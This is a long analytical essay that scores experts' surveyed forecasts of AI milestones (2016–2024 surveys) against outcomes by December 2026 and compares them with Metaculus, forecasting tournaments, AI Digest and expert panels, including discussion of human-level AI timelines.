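Always forecasting 50% gives a Brier score of 0.250 and a log loss of 0.693 in every row. The researchers score worse than that in all three rows, and also worse than a flat forecast that assigns their average probability to every milestone. At 5.5 years, they had roughly tied with the forecast based on their average.

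On the strict reading, the gap between the researchers and the 50% baseline is 0.011, about a quarter of its standard error. Changing a single verdict could reverse it. The score would fall to 0.236 if Angry Birds counted as feasible, or to 0.233 if the theorem milestone counted as unmet. On the other two readings, the gap is about 0.10, or 2.4 standard errors. That would normally be convincing, but the standard errors wrongly treat the milestones as independent.

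A judge could also choose whichever verdict gives the researchers a better score on each disputed milestone, counting laundry, StarCraft, Angry Birds and the Taylor Swift song as met and the others as unmet. The score would then be 0.214, but it is hard to think of a principle that would produce those verdicts.

### The mathematics milestones

Nine of the 32 ten-year medians are exactly 50%, and a 50% forecast gets the same score whether or not the milestone was met. Arguments over whether AI has met the milestones for translation, reading aloud, Python and "all Atari games" therefore don't affect the score.

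If AI had met no further milestones after February 2023, and Levermore's revised judgements still held, the ten-year forecasts would have scored 0.202. This is how that becomes the strict score:

| Change since February 2023 | Effect on the Brier score |
|---|---|
| Putnam competition met | +0.028 |
| Publishable theorems met | +0.028 |
| History essay met | +0.016 |
| Explaining game moves now disputed, counted as unmet | −0.013 |
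| Total | +0.059 |

Under strict scoring, the forecasts lose to the 50% baseline only because of the two mathematics milestones. Without them, the score would be 0.205. The respondents could have beaten the baseline without foreseeing the result. If their medians for these two milestones had been 20% instead of 5%, they would have scored 0.245.

The longer-range answers were even further off. The median respondent gave the theorem milestone a 20% chance within 20 years and a 40% chance within 50, so at least half of this group thought AI would probably still be unable to do it in 2066. For the Putnam competition, the median was a 50% chance within 50 years.

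These two milestones are far from independent, because a system good enough at one is likely to make progress on the other. The 1 in 400 chance of two independent 5% events both happening therefore doesn't apply. The researchers had one very large surprise in mathematics, which appears twice in the list of milestones. They would have looked far worse if the list had included six mathematics milestones, and fairly good if it had included none.

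The best-seller milestone, which had a median forecast of 1%, could worsen the log score even more. If a judge decided that a current model could write a novel good enough for the best-seller list, the strict Brier score would rise from 0.261 to 0.292 and the log score from 0.780 to 0.923.

### Were the probabilities too low?

Grouping the milestones by forecast gives a rough check of calibration at ten years.

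| Chance given in 2016 | Milestones | Expected to be met | Met, strict | Met, mixed | Met, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10% | 4 | 0.2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 20–30% | 9 | 2.3 | 1 | 7 | 9 |
| 40–60% | 15 | 7.4 | 8 | 11 | 14 |
| 65–90% | 4 | 3.0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| All | 32 | 12.9 | 13 | 22 | 29 |

Under strict judging, 13 milestones were met, and the researchers expected 12.9. Levermore found similar agreement in 2023, and in both cases errors in opposite directions cancel out in the total. Outside mathematics, the strict column is close to what we would expect if the researchers were well calibrated.

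The mixed column is very different, mainly because of the milestones the researchers gave a 20–30% chance. Seven of those nine count as met, including recognizing an object from one photograph and working out the laws of a virtual world. If that reading is right, the researchers were much too cautious about what AI could do by 2026, except in games. So whether the 2016 forecasts were about right or far too cautious depends on a handful of tasks that a well-funded lab could probably test in a few months.

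### The other half of the respondents

The respondents who named years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance can also be scored at ten years. Their medians give the ten-year probability directly for 24 milestones. For five more, the probability comes from a straight line between two answers. For the last three, the 90% year fell before the ten-year mark, so the probability stays at 90%. This half of the sample expected 18.4 milestones to be met, compared with 12.9 for the half that gave probabilities.

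| Reading | Fixed-years framing | Fixed-probabilities framing | Average of the two forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.261 | 0.325 | 0.277 |
| Mixed | 0.354 | 0.321 | 0.321 |
| Lenient | 0.347 | 0.221 | 0.268 |

Which half forecast better therefore depends on how the disputed milestones are judged. People who named years were more optimistic about AI, so they score well if those milestones count as met and badly if not. They gave a 90% chance to five of the disputed milestones: telephone banking, StarCraft, the 20-minute Atari test, laundry and Angry Birds. On the strict reading, which counts them as unmet, these five account for 39% of the group's total penalty.

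The framing effect seemed a minor problem at 5.5 years, when both halves had similar scores. At ten years it changes the Brier score by as much as 0.13, which is more than the gap between the researchers and the 50% baseline. The average of the two forecasts is more stable, and it scores worse than the baseline's 0.25 on all three readings. If a strict judge also rejects the theorem milestone, the average forecast scores 0.251, practically the same as the baseline.

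### Forecasts of 0%

None of the 32 milestones has a median of 0%, so the log score is always finite. Zeros do appear in the survey's separate questions about occupations. AI Impacts reports that the median respondent in the fixed-years framing gave a 0% chance that unaided machines could do an AI researcher's job better and more cheaply than people within ten years, and a 1% chance within twenty.

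If an event with a median forecast of 0% happened within the ten years, the log penalty would be infinite. Any small number substituted for the zero would be arbitrary, so it is better to use the mean of the individual answers, which is above zero if at least one person answered above 0%. This matters more for the occupations than for the milestones, because the median for full automation of labour was also 0% at ten years.

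### The 2022 survey so far

The same outcomes can be used to score the later surveys, because the milestones hardly changed. According to AI Impacts, the edits to the task descriptions were minor and kept them accurate. However, the ten-year answers from 2022 can't be checked until mid-2032. So far, the only answers whose dates have passed are some from the fixed-probabilities framing.

Alexander's verdict of 2023 was that nine milestones had come too early for the 2022 respondents and none too late. The record since then is more mixed:

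| Milestone | Median date, 2022 survey | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Angry Birds | 2024 | Disputed |
| Putnam competition | 2027 | Met by late 2025 |
| Laundry | 2027 | Disputed |
| Best-seller | 2032 | Unmet |
| Publishable theorems | 2037 | Met in 2026 |

Angry Birds is the first milestone that could count as late. The forecast date for the Putnam milestone was less than two years too late, compared with about eleven years for the theorem milestone. The 2022 respondents gave much earlier dates for both than the 2016 respondents had, but they came close to the actual pace only for competition problems with known answers.

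The median forecasts in the 2022 survey gave 16 milestones a 50% chance of being met by mid-2027, exactly five years later. A 50% forecast gets the same Brier score whether or not the milestone is met, so these 16 can only be scored by counting how many are met. If the forecasts were well calibrated, about eight should be met by then, give or take a few. AI has already met at least four (poker, list sorting, open-ended questions and Putnam).

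### The 2023 survey so far

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* repeated the earlier questions almost word for word and added seven new tasks. Its ten-year forecasts come due in October 2033. Calculating a Brier score after three years would require fitting curves to the individual answers, which Grace and colleagues have published in anonymized form.

The paper's chart of the aggregate forecasts allows a simpler check, because it lists the 39 tasks in the order they were expected. Fine-tuning a language model is 18th, and the paper gives it at least a 50% chance by 2028, so the 17 tasks before it must have had at least that chance by then too. The other 21 were expected later.

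| Position in the 2023 forecast | Tasks | Met before the survey | Met since | Disputed | Unmet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 18 | 18 | 8 | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| Last 21 | 21 | 2 | 4 | 11 | 4 |

(The seven new tasks need verdicts as well. Building a payment website, fine-tuning a language model, patching a security flaw and solving a long-standing mathematics problem count as met. Replicating a machine learning paper and writing a new one count as disputed, and wiring a house as unmet.)

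The order of the forecasts gives little evidence that researchers could predict which tasks AI would meet first. AI has met 11 of the first 18 tasks and only six of the last 21, but most of that gap comes from tasks that AI could already do when the survey took place. Putting the history essay near the top of the list in October 2023, for example, showed some knowledge of existing systems, not foresight. Of the tasks that were still open, AI has since met three of ten in the first group and four of 19 in the second, a difference in the right direction but far too small to mean much.

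The four late ones include the two tasks at the end of the list, publishable theorems and the long-standing mathematics problem. The second task is to pick a problem from a list such as the Millennium Prize problems and solve it "without more input from humans", so a strict judge might want to know exactly how much help the systems had. Even so, respondents expected AI to write a best-selling novel 20 years before it could do either mathematics task, and so far the mathematics has come first.

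The forecast for the long-standing mathematics problem was also hard to reconcile with the respondents' other answers. The chart places it after 2047, the 50% date for machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Those tasks include solving hard mathematics problems, so the forecast for the problem should be no later. The two questions were worded differently and went to partly different sets of respondents, which may explain part of the contradiction.

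ChatGPT and GPT-4 had done little to change forecasts for mathematics. In the fixed-probabilities framing, Grace and colleagues compared the trimmed mean number of years to a 50% chance in 2022 and 2023. For the best-seller it fell by six years, the largest drop of any task. For theorems it rose by only 0.08 years, though the 95% interval is wide, at about seven years in each direction. The respondents had seen language models write well and moved their forecasts for writing, but they seem not to have expected the same models to become good at proofs.

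### The 2024 survey

The results of the 2024 survey, which AI Impacts had not yet published on October 31, 2025, have since appeared under the title AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, with the subtitle "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". (The summary calls it the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, but AI Impacts' own list gives 2,778 respondents for 2023.)

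The 2024 survey's ten-year answers can't be scored until 2034. The forecasts for a 10% or 50% chance within one or two years can be scored now, but they cover only the milestones that respondents thought were close, so a score based on them alone would leave out any that arrived unexpectedly early. The answers about mathematics are the most informative ones to check first. If the median forecast for publishable theorems was still more than ten years away in 2024, researchers failed to foresee the change even about two years before it happened.

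## How do the surveyed researchers compare with other forecasters?

Like the researchers in 2022, most other forecasters have expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. It is harder to say who was more accurate, because the groups answered different questions in different years.

### Why the scores can't be ranked

The forecasting site Metaculus had a Brier score of 0.207 on its AI questions, and Levermore scored the 2016 survey at 0.21. These similar scores don't show equal skill, because a Brier score depends on the questions as well as the forecaster. As Metaculus points out, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would score worse than 0.207 on any question whose true probability is between about 30% and 70%. A mediocre forecaster can therefore score better than an excellent one by answering easier questions.

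Ranking two groups of forecasters requires asking them the same questions on the same date and scoring their answers against the same outcomes. The date matters because later forecasters know more. Metaculus users can change their forecasts until a question closes, and the site's analysis averages the penalty, which is the squared error, over the whole period. If an event happens after two years, someone who said 50% throughout gets 0.25, while someone who switched from 50% to 90% after the first year gets (0.25 + 0.01)/2 = 0.13. The researchers surveyed in 2016 could not update their answers.

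A recent dispute shows how much the dates of forecasts can matter when comparing forecasters. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, announced that *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts), objected in *Not So Fast* that the institute was comparing constantly improving AI systems with human forecasts from a single round in 2024. The institute adjusts statistically for the difference in dates, but Good Judgment argues that this adjustment becomes less reliable every month. The objection is sound, although the company has an obvious interest in the answer.

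How the disputed milestones are judged matters just as much, because that alone can put the researchers' score at 5.5 years clearly ahead of Metaculus's or clearly behind it.

Metaculus's 2023 analysis covers 64 yes-or-no questions about AI, with 10,497 forecasts by 2,052 users. The Community Prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, scored 0.207. The site also calculates a Metaculus Prediction, which gives more weight to users with good records and pushes the result away from 50%. It scored 0.182. Both beat the 0.25 from always saying 50%, but the survey's results show that this baseline can be weak. If fewer than 29% of the 64 questions had resolved as "yes", someone who forecast that exact percentage for every question would have beaten the Community Prediction.

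Metaculus also simulated its questions as if the Community Prediction were perfectly calibrated. Nearly a quarter of the simulations produced a score worse than 0.207, so the real score isn't evidence that the users were badly calibrated. They did better on 88 questions that asked for a number or a date, where the Community Prediction had a continuous ranked probability score of 0.096, against 0.172 for treating every value in the allowed range as equally likely. The analysis doesn't show whether users expected slower or faster AI progress than occurred, because many of the questions were about funding, laws or company strategy, and the scores don't show the direction of errors.

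### Experts and superforecasters on the same questions

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament comes much closer to a fair comparison, but it doesn't include the survey. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 superforecasters and specialists make forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and rewarded them for accuracy and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had outcomes, and the institute reported the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025).

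The questions had different kinds of answers, such as a probability, a price or a test score, so the institute reports accuracy in standard deviations. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, about the distance from the 50th to the 57th percentile, and the difference was not statistically significant. Domain experts answering questions in their own field did about as well as superforecasters. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who were 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

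On AI, however, the two groups were not equal. These are the probabilities they gave to what AI went on to achieve on three language model tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad:

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
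| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, the superforecasters more so. If these figures are the chances of AI doing at least that well that soon, a calibrated group would average about 50% over many such questions, because results would beat the median forecast about half the time. With four independent questions, a calibrated group would average 24.6% or less about 4% of the time, and the superforecasters' 9.7% or less about 0.1% of the time. The four questions are not independent, since better language models helped with all of them, so the evidence against the superforecasters is weaker than that, but it still clearly suggests that they underestimated progress.

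Experts may have forecast AI progress more accurately than superforecasters because they were more optimistic about their own field, rather than because they understood it better. Specialists in climate technology also expected more progress than superforecasters did, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result. Experts expected clean hydrogen to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the total was 0.01 million. If specialists do tend to be more optimistic about the technology they work on, AI researchers' forecasts will look good when AI moves fast, whether or not the researchers know why it is moving fast.

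Individual participants failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A forecast of no change would have done very poorly on the AI benchmarks, where scores rose even faster than the experts expected.

The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the individual forecasts, roughly the distance from the 50th to the 84th percentile. But there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change algorithm, and none that it beat the trend. The survey's scores are for the whole group, so comparing them with a typical superforecaster's score would give the researchers a large advantage that comes only from aggregation.

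The tournament took place at almost the same time as the 2022 survey, whose respondents also expected progress to be slower than it was. Their closest shared question is about competition mathematics. The survey's median respondent gave AI a 50% chance of matching the best Putnam entrants within five years, which implies an 18% to 34% chance within three years, by July 2025, depending on the shape of the probability curve. The tournament's experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of winning a gold medal at the Olympiad by then, and the superforecasters gave it 2.3%. The Putnam, a contest for university students, is harder, so the surveyed researchers seem to have done better here. The comparison favors them somewhat, because they only had to say when a lab *could* do it, while the tournament's participants had to predict whether an AI would actually win gold.

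### Forecasting a score instead of a milestone

Benchmarks avoid most of the arguments about whether AI has met a milestone. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, offered prizes for forecasts of benchmark scores. A year later, the best score on MATH was about 50%, compared with a median forecast of about 13%. On MMLU it was about 67%, compared with a forecast of 57%. The forecasters slightly overestimated progress in making image classifiers resist deliberately misleading pictures, but their error on MATH was far larger than the others. The tournament's participants forecast MATH and MMLU again in 2022, around the time these results came out, and again underestimated progress.

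Forecasters did better in AI Digest's survey for 2025, which had 421 participants. AI Digest recruited them mainly through X and its newsletter, and most had worked in AI for five years or less, if at all. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, compared their median forecasts with the results at the end of the year. The last column below shows the expected improvement divided by the actual improvement, so 100% would be a perfect forecast.

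| Benchmark | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result | Expected gain / actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 96% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 177% |

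Two forecasts were nearly exact, two underestimated progress and one overestimated it. The FrontierMath median was nearly exact partly by luck, because it combined forecasts that were too low with others that were too high. OpenAI announced its o3 model around the time the survey opened, and the best score jumped from 2% to about 24%. People who answered before the announcement had a median about 30% below the final result, and people who answered afterwards had one about 10% above it.

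Some participants also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Across the five benchmarks, 81% of the 684 ranges did. This is excellent calibration, but the evidence is much weaker than the number of ranges suggests because all of them were for the same five results. For company revenue and public concern about AI, only 65% of the ranges contained the answer.

The participants expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure in the questionnaire, though Epoch AI notes that even someone who tripled the correct starting figure would have forecast only $19.2 billion. The participants overestimated how many Americans would name computers or technological advances as the country's most important problem, expecting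 2% when about 0.6% did.

They also estimated the chances that OpenAI would raise its own rating of its models' risks. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and 65% for autonomy, and OpenAI raised its rating in all three categories. The Brier score for those three forecasts is 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. Overall, the survey's forecasts were good on benchmarks, too slow on revenue and weapons risk, and too fast on public concern.

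### The forecasts that are coming due now

The Forecasting Research Institute's newer project, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), surveys experts, superforecasters and the general public every month. In its early results, the forecasts mostly predicted slower progress than occurred.

In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after that survey round closed, four or five years earlier than the experts expected. A reader of the post pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and one more or one fewer would have moved its score by almost seven points. The experts' 14% forecast for 2026 corresponds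 to about two problems. They did underestimate AI, but a gap of about three problems is a smaller mistake than an error of four or five years suggests.

Another question used a measure from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates the length of the software tasks an AI can complete with 80% success, measured by how long they take a human. In April and May 2026, the longest estimate for any AI was 1.5 hours, and experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR announced a result of 3.1 hours before the forecasting round had closed, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

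Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who belongs to the panel, has made his own tally of its forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives several more examples:

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most panelists) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | About 4% (most panelists) | 5.7% |
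| OpenAI and Anthropic's annualized revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

A tally like this in the middle of the period is biased towards finding that forecasts were too slow. The best score on a benchmark can only go up, so a forecast for the end of 2026 can turn out to be too low before then, but not too high. Scoring only the milestones that AI has already met creates the same problem. Still, AI passed some of these forecasts so early that the bias can't explain much of the result. Most of the panelists also correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been much.

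FrontierMath allows an unusually direct comparison with AI Digest's participants, who had expected a score of 40% by the end of 2025. Todd joined the panel in August 2025, when much more was known, and forecast only 32% for a year later. AI Digest's participants had seen a starting score of 24% from OpenAI's own test of o3, while Epoch AI measured o3 at about 19%, which may explain part of the gap. But AI Digest had attracted people who expected very rapid progress, and in this case they were right.

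Almost nobody predicted the progress in original mathematics, though Todd names Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, as one of the few who did. In December 2024, the median respondent to AI Impacts' survey expected AI to solve a long-standing problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. AI seems to have solved a Millennium problem in September 2026, although formally validating the result could take several years. Todd, a panelist who was more optimistic than most, had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027. The survey's median of 30 years implies the same 7% chance, assuming the chance is constant from year to year.

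Some forecasters have erred in the other direction. Todd finds that the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and that events have moved at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, a scenario about very rapid progress. The forecasts from a year or two ago that now look most accurate often came from people accused of hype.

### What the other projects do differently

The most important difference from the 2016 survey is probably how far ahead people had to forecast. AI Digest's participants looked one year ahead and could extend a line on a chart, while the 2016 respondents looked ten years ahead, mostly at milestones that had no chart. Asking about measurable quantities would have made the 2016 forecasts easier to score, but it is hard to find a benchmark that stays useful for ten years. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario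 Analysis* that the best systems often get close to the maximum score on leading benchmarks within two years.

Fixed criteria can also change. OSWorld's developers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, halfway through AI Digest's forecasting year. AI Digest also had to drop a question about AI's ability to persuade people because OpenAI removed that category from its risk framework. The survey's laundry milestone is vague, but it still means the same as it did in 2016.

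AI Impacts has paid respondents about $50 for a survey that takes about 15 minutes. The tournament's participants competed for rewards and argued with one another for four months, but both the specialists and the superforecasters still underestimated AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither group changed the other's views much. Better incentives might improve the researchers' answers, but they would probably not have prevented the errors about language models or mathematics.

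The expert panel has a clearer advantage in showing whether forecasters change their minds, because it questions the same people repeatedly. When the survey's median changes between rounds, it is hard to tell whether researchers changed their minds or different researchers answered. In mid-2025, and again nine months later, panelists forecast how important AI would be in 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is a technology like credit cards and 8 is one like electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

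### Can near milestones tell us about human-level AI?

The milestones would be much more useful if people who forecast them well were also right about more distant events. Nobody can test this directly for human-level AI until it arrives, but the tournament offers an indirect test because participants also estimated the risks to humanity by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between short-run accuracy and views on every long-term risk it checked, and none was statistically significant. The results therefore give no clear reason to favour one view of those risks on the grounds that more accurate forecasters hold it.

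This doesn't prove that the two are unrelated. Thirty-eight questions give a noisy measure of skill, which makes a real correlation look weaker. If luck accounted for 70% of the variation in participants' scores, a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as 0.2 × √0.3 = 0.11. With 169 people, a correlation below about 0.15 can't be distinguished from zero. Most of the questions also weren't about AI. On the few that were, the specialists did better than the superforecasters, and Karger and colleagues found that specialists were also more worried about AI in the long run. This slightly supports the worried side, but it rests on four related results.

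AI Digest's survey tests forecasts about AI only. Epoch AI split its participants into those who expected human-level AI by 2030 and those who expected it later. The later group forecast 2025 scores on the five benchmarks slightly more accurately, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). This is not very surprising, because someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think human-level AI is decades away. Benchmarks leave out most of what makes jobs difficult.

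Groups do in fact differ by that much:

| Forecasters | Asked in | 50% date | For what |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' respondents | 2023 | 2047 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people |
| AI Digest's participants | About the start of 2025 | 2030 | Almost the same definition |
| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | 2060 | "Advanced AI" |
| Expert panel, experts | 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 | Most panelists agree that AI can do nearly all non-physical work |
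| Expert panel, superforecasters | 2026 | 2047, if before 2100 | The same |

(The tournament's date comes from *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*.) The "if" in the last two rows matters because the median expert on the panel gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100. If it did, the median expert gave a 50% chance of it happening by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. The overall probability therefore reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (50/80), which is at about 2057 on a straight line between the two dates. Panelists answering this question were also forecasting other panelists' opinions. Comments on *Introducing LEAP* record that the institute had to correct its own report after a mistake about another question of this type.

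The forecasts in the first two rows use nearly the same definition but differ by 17 years. AI Digest's participants have the better record on benchmarks, but they forecast only one year ahead, and the participants who expected human-level AI soonest were no more accurate than the rest. Their record is therefore a poor reason to prefer 2030 to 2047.

A better argument for an earlier date is that most of these groups, including the surveyed researchers, expected the same advances to take longer than they did. If the same caution affects their long-range forecasts, human-level AI should come earlier than they say. The researchers' errors in mathematics support this, because they had expected publishable theorems to take decades. But the argument holds only if the remaining tasks are like mathematics and not like assembling LEGO, and the climate results show that experts can also be much too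 optimistic about a technology.

There is very little evidence about accuracy over decades. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes a study of about one million resolved questions on four forecasting platforms. Collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some of the most consequential areas. They looked ahead hours to years, not decades. Kahn and Wiener's 33-year forecasts are closer in length and did badly, but they reflect the judgement of two people in the 1960s. The tournament will eventually help, because its designers chose questions for 2024, 2030 and 2050 to compare accuracy over the three periods (*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*). Sarma and colleagues conclude that forecasters of human-level AI have too few resolved forecasts to check their calibration.

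Grace and colleagues themselves see signs that their respondents are not accurate forecasters, and the long-range answers support that view. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which respondents gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. The equivalent date for machines being able to take over all human labour was 2116, 69 years later, although jobs are made of tasks. At most one of these dates can be close to the truth, unless the last few jobs are extraordinarily hard to automate for reasons unrelated to their tasks. Katja Grace writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that there "seems little reason to think these forecasts are highly reliable".

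Grace nevertheless thinks the answers are worth having, because governments deciding whether to regulate AI or speed it up already rely on some view of the future. She would use good quantitative models where they exist. Otherwise, she thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision.

The tournament partly supports this reply. Experts were far more accurate than educated members of the public, at least over three years, but a simple trend line did as well as the median of all the participants. Someone forecasting next year's benchmark scores should probably start with the trend line and use experts to adjust it. No trend line leads directly to the year when machines can do every task, so there are fewer alternatives to the survey for that forecast. That makes 2047 one of the better guesses available, but it doesn't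 make it accurate. Sarma and colleagues therefore advise governments to prepare for a range of dates, including the possibility that human-level AI is only one to four years away, as some company leaders predict.
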